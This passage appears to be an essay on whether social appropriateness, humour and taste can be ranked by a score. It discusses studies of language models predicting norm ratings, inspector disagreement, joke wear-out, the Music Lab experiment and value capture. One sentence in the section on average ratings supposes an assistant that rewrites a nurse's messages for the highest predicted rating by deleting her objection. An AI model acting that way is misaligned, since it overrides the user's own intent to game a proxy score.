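The objection is that permanent fuzziness gives up value. If the editor would settle on a weight of 0.7 after some thought, then A is worth 7.2, and choosing D loses 1.7 points for no benefit. A defender can reply that this loss is real only if there is a weight to discover. If incompleteness would remain after all the reasoning (Sen's "assertive" incompleteness), there is no correct score for D to fall short of. For jokes, some of the fuzziness can surely be removed, so it makes sense to narrow the range as votes come in and keep only the fuzziness that remains.

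Fuzziness also does not protect against a flaw that every version of the score shares. If the caption "sorry" got full marks under every admissible weighting, it would still rank first when captions were judged by their worst score.

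## Judging what is socially appropriate

To judge whether a remark is tactful or rude, we have to judge what the speaker is doing by making it, and people can do very different things with the same words. "Sorry" failed as a caption for 44 different cartoons, but it is the right thing to say after stepping on someone's foot. A neighbour who says "I'm sorry for your loss" to a widow at her husband's funeral is being kind. A tennis player who says it to a beaten opponent is gloating, or teasing if they are old friends. If the driver who killed the husband says it to the widow, it is an insult, because people say it about deaths they had no part in.

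A program that reads only the sentence has to give all three speakers the same score, when it should be scoring an act in a situation. The caption contest avoids this difficulty by keeping the cartoon, the page and the readers fixed, but nobody can keep the circumstances of everyday life constant.

### The contextualist argument

Contextualists draw a stronger conclusion from such cases:

1. How appropriate an act is depends on the situation.
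2. Nobody can list all the possible situations in advance.
3. So there is no ranking of acts by how appropriate they are.

One can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. The first premise shows only that the score can't depend on the act alone. It could depend on the act and the situation together:

score = f(act, situation)

The neighbour and the driver then get different scores because they are different inputs. This follows Broome's advice to include the circumstances in the description. The second premise is no obstacle either, since a function doesn't need a list. The rule for addition, for example, works for pairs of numbers that nobody has written down.

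Contextualists can answer that no description is ever complete. If the neighbour had been having an affair with the husband, the condolence would seem shameless, unless the widow knew and had forgiven them both. One more fact could reverse the verdict again. If any fact can do this, nobody could learn the function, even though it would still exist, because no two situations are alike in every respect and past verdicts would therefore be no guide to the next one.

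So the argument doesn't rule out a ranking, but it raises the practical question of how short a description can be before the missing facts change many verdicts. People manage with very incomplete information. For example, most guests at a funeral avoid giving offence, though they rarely know the family's whole history. Researchers could test this directly by showing judges a short description, then a longer one, and counting how many change their minds.

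### Reading in church

The best evidence comes from studies that use very short descriptions. Researchers ask people for *appropriateness ratings*, which measure ideas about how one should behave rather than how people do behave (*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*). *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and belching, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. It used ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

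They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation between scenarios and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants had larger average errors. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came closer to the average ratings than 96.0–98.7% of participants, even after the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give.

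This comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. If half the participants rate an act 2 and half rate it 8, every participant is three points from the average, while a model that answers 5 matches it exactly. The published standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about two points, so participants disagreed a lot. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared norm, not a private preference. That is plausible for fighting in church but less so for kissing at the movies. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made a fairer comparison by using 320 people's estimates of the norms. The six models it tested still clearly beat the average person, and hybrids of human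 and model estimates did even better.

A few words are therefore enough to predict the average American's verdict on many everyday acts, which counts against the idea that verdicts depend on endless detail. But the participants also saw only those few words, and each had to imagine the rest. The study shows that models can predict how people react to a bare description. It doesn't test whether models can tell the neighbour from the driver, because the scenarios never mention who is acting or what that person has done before.

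Some of the largest errors seem to come from this missing detail. The table shows four scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did especially badly:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
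| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured someone reading a hymn or a prayer in church, while most of the models treated reading as a distraction from the service. If so, the models may have applied the right norm to the wrong act, and specifying what the person was reading would fix the error. They also suggest that people were more tolerant of mumbling because it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody asked the participants what they had imagined.

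The models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between the errors of any two models. A developer who uses one model to check another's social judgements will therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the errors were independent.

### Longer descriptions

A *situational judgement test* gives a fuller description of a difficult social situation, often at work, and the test-taker picks the most effective of several responses. Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, reports that Claude, Microsoft Copilot and a third chatbot chose better responses than human participants. Much stronger systems have since replaced all three. Such a test also leaves out much of what makes tact difficult, because a tactful person has to notice the relevant details and think of something to say, and the test supplies both. A high score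 shows agreement with the answer key, which test makers often base on expert opinion.

The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole supplies messier cases. People describe a quarrel, often over several paragraphs, and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Researchers have used these votes to train and test models. The posts include the history and relationships that "reading in church" lacks, but one of the parties wrote the description. A model that predicts the votes perfectly has learned how readers react to that person's account, and they might have voted differently after hearing the other side.

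### Ninety societies

The country is part of the situation too. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, then asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings:

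| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Correlation with the survey across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the models ranked acts well within a society. They were much worse at estimating which societies would mind a given act more, and they made societies look about twice as similar as they are. A traveller who asked one of these models for advice would hear a lot that is true almost everywhere, but much less about the local differences that travellers need to know.

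The models did better on some behaviours than others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and only 0.07 for talking. Accuracy was generally higher for acts that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences over such acts, so the models' training data cover them better.

In 16 societies the researchers also wrote the prompts in a local language, which raised the correlations only modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the differences between the two countries' ratings, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia,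 with the United States second.

The survey did not use representative samples, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. But this probably isn't the main reason GPT-5's answers correlated only weakly with people's ratings across societies. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its answers with students' ratings, the correlation was 0.30, only slightly higher than the 0.28 they got by asking about people in general.

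The models also had trouble with change over time. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, for scenarios from an older survey. Someone who guessed that every act had become more acceptable would have been right about the direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65% of the time, but the other three models scored below 56%.

These results expose a weakness in the situation-as-input reply, because a function can take the situation as an input and still respond to it too little. Every prompt in the main test named the society, but changing the name did not change the estimates enough. However, the results don't support the contextualist view that there is nothing general to learn, because the 2025 survey found a pattern in how societies differ. Societies whose morality emphasises care and liberty over purity were more permissive overall,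 especially about vulgar acts, but stricter about acts that bother other people in a particular situation. A model that had learned this pattern could make reasonable guesses about combinations it had never seen.

### What an average rating leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of the average rating can be a poor guide to conduct. Suppose someone at a party tells a joke about stammering. Of the 40 guests, 38 rate it 8 out of 9, and the two who stammer rate it 0. The average is 7.6, which makes the joke look acceptable. Voting rules also fail minorities who care a great deal, but here it is doubtful that the other 38 ratings should even count equally, because the joke was not about those guests.

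An average rating also omits people's reasons. Suppose a model correctly predicts that people will disapprove of a joke at a funeral. If they would disapprove because the dead man's mother would be hurt, the joke may be fine once she has gone home. If they think jokes are disrespectful in a church, it will still be inappropriate after she leaves. The rating is the same in both cases, so you need the reason to work out what to do when the situation changes. andreiski imagines a client who asks a therapist whether to break up with a partner, and the therapist replies that one could break up or not. That is useless to someone who has to decide, and adding the percentage of people who would choose each option would not help much.

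A rating also doesn't show what will happen to someone who breaks the norm. If correcting the boss in public gets an average rating of 2, we still don't know whether the boss would laugh it off or fire the speaker. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) use the term *metanorms* for people's expectations about who will enforce a norm and how.

Finally, people can dispute the norm itself. andreiski distinguishes working *within* norms from working *on* them, which means examining the standards, comparing them with alternatives and revising them. For example, in a hospital where junior staff are not supposed to contradict senior doctors in meetings, a nurse who thinks this rule endangers patients may know exactly how colleagues would rate an objection. The nurse thinks they ought to rate it differently, and predicting their ratings more accurately does not address whether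 they should.

A defender of prediction can say that forecasting disapproval is not the same as endorsing it. The forecast may even help the nurse choose the right moment. This reply holds as long as the nurse sees the forecast and decides what to do with it. It fails if an assistant rewrites the nurse's messages to get the highest predicted rating, because the easiest way to raise the rating is to remove the objection.

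### Two inspectors in one kitchen

An organisation could instead write down its standards, so that the people they affect can read them and argue about them. Much can still depend on who applies them. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial in King County, which includes Seattle. For 16 weeks, half of the county's food-safety inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants in randomly chosen pairs. The two inspectors saw the same kitchen, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, despite sharing a written code.

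Two Seattle inspectors watched the same restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to record a violation. Both were there, so the disagreement did not arise from a poor description of the situation. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors cited violations differently even when they agreed about the risk, although a 2016 article by Ho and Elias says they also differed about how serious the risks were. Part of the difficulty is the wording of the rules. Health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods, for instance, and a code of conduct that requires "appropriate" language would leave at least as much to the reader's judgment.

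The inspectors in the trial later recorded 17–19% more violations than the control group, including on visits they made alone. Differences between inspectors also appeared to shrink, mainly because the more lenient ones became stricter, but substantial differences remained.

No group in the trial received only more rules, so the trial can't show that more rules don't help. The county also used the paired visits to find the items that inspectors scored least consistently, wrote clearer standards for those items and trained inspectors to apply them. The improvement may have come from the discussions, the new standards or both. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) cites evidence that rules have reduced differences between judges in criminal sentencing, but that overly complex rules have increased differences between officials elsewhere. The trial does suggest that comparing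 verdicts on the same case is a good way to find the rules that need work.

Inspectors could agree with one another and still not apply the code sensibly. In 2010 an inspector in New York cited a cocktail bar because its menu did not warn customers clearly enough about raw egg white. A second inspector might well have agreed, but the health department overruled the citation after bartenders and food writers protested.

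## When novelty and rankings change what people like

Making the situation an input to the score answers many of the contextualist's examples. The contextualist is harder to answer when people's standards shift in response to what others have made, repeated and ranked. A joke, for example, is less funny after a hundred tellings, whereas a raw egg is just as risky however often it is inspected.

One version of this argument is that anything you could optimise in comedy is arbitrary. Jokes age badly and often fail in other cultures. They also have to follow a formula closely enough for people to recognise them as jokes, but depart from it enough to be surprising.

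The usual reply is that optimisation is relative to a goal, and the goal doesn't need a justification. A comedian can aim to make a particular audience laugh even if what people find funny is arbitrary. There can also be more than one optimal choice. If three jokes would get equally big laughs, the comedian can pick any of them.

Jokes age because humour is *anti-inductive*. Induction means expecting the future to resemble the past, but in an anti-inductive field, patterns tend to disappear once people notice them. If traders notice that a share always rises on Fridays, they buy it on Thursday, and the Friday rise vanishes. Similarly, once audiences learn that the third item in a comic list is the absurd one, they see it coming. Optimising humour therefore means choosing jokes again and again rather than finding the best joke once.

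The sceptic can still say that people need some arbitrariness to be creative, and that a writer may have to try lines that look bad by every standard they hold. Like the case for novelty search, this point is about how to search and doesn't show that there is no goal. The writer can try many such lines and keep the ones that make people laugh.

### A joke that wears out

Suppose a joke loses half its value each time the same audience hears it, and a comedian has three jokes:

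| Joke | First hearing | Second hearing | Third hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

If the comedian has time for six jokes and tells A every time, the total is about 19.7. Telling whichever joke is worth most at the time gives the order A, B, C, A, B, C and a total of 36. Rotating the jokes is the best policy, even though people who hadn't heard any of them would always rate A highest. A chatbot that always tells its top-scoring joke therefore serves a regular user badly, even if its scores for fresh jokes are perfect.

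Rotation is not always best. Suppose instead that a joke recovers completely after one night's rest, but is worth only a fraction f of its full value if the comedian told it the night before. In the long run, telling A every night averages 10f, while alternating A and B averages 9. Alternating is much better if f is 0.5, but repeating A is better if f is above 0.9. For a song that grows on people, f could be above 1 for a while.

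The model shows that an objective function can still work when jokes become less funny with repetition. The function has to score each joke given what the audience has already heard, and there is still a best joke to tell at each point. A developer could estimate how quickly jokes wear out by asking people to rate them on the second and third hearing.

But even with perfect scheduling, somebody soon has to write new jokes. However long the comedian goes on, the three jokes can earn only 48 points in total, and the first six tellings earn 36 of them. After that, the best old joke is worth 2.5 points, so a mediocre new one worth 3 would score higher.

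Jokes also wear out when audiences hear similar ones. One pun about fish makes the next less surprising, and other comedians may already have told both. A developer could try to forecast when audiences will tire of a whole style. But if every comedian used the forecast, they might all switch to the same new style, which would then wear out sooner than predicted.

An anti-inductive field can still have a stable best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pattern, but nobody can exploit a player who picks at random, with equal chances for each move. Randomness helps less with jokes. It stops the audience from guessing the punchline, but the punchline also has to make sense once they hear it.

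### Love letters and left turns

The sociologist Harry Collins separated collective tacit knowledge from the bodily kind. In *The Shape of Actions* (1999), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between two kinds of action. An action is *mimeomorphic* if people try, or are content, to do it the same way in similar situations, and *polimorphic* otherwise. The blog DevelopSense uses driving as an example. Changing gear is mimeomorphic because drivers want to do it smoothly and mechanically, and most North American drivers leave it to the car. Merging into traffic, turning left, and knowing when to break the letter of a traffic law while keeping to its spirit are polimorphic, and people handle them differently in different places.

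Writing a love letter is polymorphic too. Someone who sent the same excellent letter to every new partner would have misunderstood what a love letter is. Whether a letter is touching also depends on what other people write, which keeps changing, so a rule that describes good letters this year may describe clichés by next year.

This is a strong argument against fixed rules, but a model that developers keep retraining on new verdicts is not a fixed rule. Language models can also write a different letter for every request, which a template can't. The deeper problem is that these letters may change what people value. If everyone knows that an eloquent letter takes ten seconds to produce, eloquence is no longer much evidence of devotion, and a clumsy handwritten note may mean more. A model trained only on reactions to older letters would miss this change, but it could learn it once people's verdicts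 reflected it. The distinction between the two kinds of action therefore shows that such a model needs a steady supply of new verdicts, not that it can never learn the standard.

### The Music Lab

Repetition makes people like what they have heard most less, but visible popularity can make them like something more. The best-known evidence comes from an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built for their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. It offered 48 songs by obscure bands. Two experts, a student-radio DJ and the music editor of a youth website, recognised none of them. The researchers also asked participants about three similar bands that weren't in the experiment and an invented one called Peter on Fire. About 15% claimed to have heard of Peter on Fire, more than claimed to have heard of two of the three real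 bands.

The 14,341 participants came mostly from the same youth website. They could play any song on the list, had to rate each one they played from one to five stars, and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest each joined one of eight *worlds*, where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

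The whole experiment ran twice. In the random-order version, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, arranged differently for each person. In the ranked version, with 7,192 people, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Seeing the counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all. In both versions, it was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the ranked list increased it further.

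The counts also made success harder to predict. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds over all 28 pairs of worlds. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group at random into two halves, each about the size of a world. A song's share differed more between worlds than between halves, and the ranked list also increased the difference between worlds.

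The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, so "quality" here means how much a song appealed to people who couldn't see anyone else's choices. The star ratings fit this measure, because listeners were more likely to download songs with higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.87). Better songs were more successful on average, but the link was loose. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any level of success.

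### Luck that adds up

A simple model shows how identical songs can have such different histories. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every newcomer downloads one of them with a probability equal to its current share. A final split of 90/10 is as likely as 50/50. If 700 people instead chose by tossing a coin, each song would get between 46% and 54% of the downloads about 95% of the time. When people copy one another, early luck grows instead of averaging out. The final split is unpredictable at the start, but after the first hundred downloads it can be forecast quite well, because the split rarely moves by more than ten percentage points from then on.

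The model exaggerates, because real participants could hear the songs. But it helps to explain why Salganik and colleagues think experts fail to predict hits even when they judge songs well and know their audience. Disagreement among judges already limits how accurately anyone can predict a single verdict, and the order in which people arrive adds a further limit on predicting a song's success.

The experiment does not show whether the counts changed what people liked or only what they listened to. The typical participant played just one song, so making a song slightly more noticeable could matter a lot. In the random-order version, downloads were 29% of plays in the independent group and 30% in the worlds. In the ranked version, the figures were 39% and 40%. The small differences between the groups suggest that the counts mostly affected which songs people played, although the totals could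 hide a higher download rate for popular songs and a lower one for unpopular songs.

This difference matters for building a better ranking. If the counts only affect which songs people play, a site can correct for this by ranking songs on downloads per play. If the counts also change how much people enjoy a song, that rate is distorted too, and the site needs judgements from people who never saw the counts to find out what people would have liked without them.

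Differences between the two versions are harder to interpret than differences within each. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the random-order version and 74% in the ranked one, though the researchers doubt that this had much effect. A song at the top of a column would also attract attention without a number beside it, so the ranked list combines the effect of position with that of popularity.

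Later experiments suggest that how items are presented makes a large difference. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), distorting information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Accurate counts therefore seem to help people find music they want. Hogg and Lerman ran a similar market with science stories and varied how they presented them. They concluded that social influence doesn't have to make success unpredictable, and that better presentation can bring popularity closer to quality.

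This affects the data that preference models learn from. Reddit shows readers a post's votes and uses them to decide which posts to display prominently, so some of the difference between a popular joke and an obscure one may be early luck. Spangher and colleagues deliberately used verdicts from such settings, because people also learn a field's norms by watching what it accepts and rewards. That makes the data realistic, but each verdict may partly reflect earlier ones. The New Yorker contest has less of this problem, because leading captions get extra ratings, which don't in themselves raise a caption's average.

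### Rankings that make themselves true

Suppose 54% of readers would choose caption A over caption B if they saw the two in random order, and listing a caption first adds six points to its share. A would get 60% if a site listed it first, but B would get 52% if the site listed B first. Either ranking would match the votes it produced, so those votes can't show which ranking the site should have published.

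This is the best case for the contextualist, because there seems to be no fixed order for the ranking to capture. But it depends on how much being listed first helps and how close the captions are. If listing a caption first added only two points, B would get 48% from the top position and still lose. B would also lose with a six-point boost if 90% of readers preferred A. Ranking an option first can make it the winner only when the options are close, which fits the finding that the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded. However, much of an optimiser's work is choosing between close options.

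A developer can still test what people choose when the order is random and the counts are hidden. This is a better test of which song people enjoy more when they hear both, because random order doesn't favour either song. The contextualist may object that this setting has no special authority, since people normally hear about songs from friends, critics and charts. That objection is fair if the aim is to predict sales.

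### When the score becomes the goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that scores can also change people's values, an effect he calls *value capture*. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and start to pursue the simplified version instead. For example, a comedian might start posting jokes online to share an odd way of seeing the world, and a year later care mainly about likes.

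By then, a model that predicts likes also predicts which jokes the comedian will be pleased with, because the comedian has adopted the model's standard. Comparing the model's scores with the comedian's current verdicts would not reveal this change, and the agreement would look like evidence that the model had learned the comedian's original standard. It would be better to compare the scores with jokes the comedian chose before seeing any likes.

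A change in what someone likes is not always a loss. A beginner who cooks for a competition may learn from the scoring sheet to notice texture, and be glad of it afterwards. To show that a score has done harm, a critic has to identify something the person used to value and would still value on reflection. For example, a comedian who has dropped the odd jokes that nobody liked may miss them, or may be happy to have learned what an audience enjoys.

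### Making the judgement oneself

A score could take over an activity people enjoy even if it didn't change their values. Nguyen's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* starts from a puzzle about art. We argue about paintings and return to them to check our impressions, as if we wanted to get the right answer. But if that were all we wanted, we should defer to experts, as we do with doctors, and most of us think that would be a poor way to appreciate art.

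Nguyen's solution is to compare appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but often they play for the sake of playing, so looking up the answer to a puzzle defeats the purpose. Likewise, we aim at correct judgements of art, but most of the value is in the looking, interpreting and exploring we do to reach them.

Nguyen imagines Brandon, who visits museums with an audio tour. He follows its directions about where to look and accepts its verdicts once he can see the qualities it describes. His judgements are reliable and he has seen every painting for himself, but he never chooses what to notice or forms his own interpretation. Nguyen compares him with Kate, who thinks hard about the films she watches but also makes confident claims about films she hasn't seen, based on the director's earlier work. Some of her claims are unfounded, yet Nguyen thinks her aesthetic life is going much better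 than Brandon's. Counting their correct verdicts could easily favour Brandon.

In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen adds that we could use expert testimony about art, but have adopted social norms against it, much as players accept the rules of a game. If that is right, the objection to replacing our own judgement with a score would apply even if the score were perfectly accurate.

The argument seems stronger for paintings than for captions, since few people study a caption for an hour. But something similar happens on a small scale when a joke leaves the listener to work out how the punchline fits. Someone who has to have it explained ends up with the same information but usually doesn't laugh.

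Defenders of scores can reply that people need help deciding what to look at. Someone who read all 6,000 entries in a caption contest would spend most of the time on failures, and the Music Lab's participants played fewer than four of the 48 songs on average. Nguyen notes that his argument is compatible with several accounts of recommendations, including Robert Hopkins's view that people have no duty to judge a work for themselves until they have seen it, because they can't judge it before then. Readers can use a score to choose what to read and still form their own opinion of it.

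The two are hard to separate in practice, because a reader who knows that a caption ranked first may try harder to find it funny. A site could use the scores to choose which captions to show, shuffle them for each visitor, and reveal the scores only after the visitor has voted. Visitors would still get help finding good captions but would have to judge them for themselves, and their votes would be more useful for training the next scorer. This would not solve the problem of captions the site never shows, since visitors can't learn to like a kind of joke they never see.
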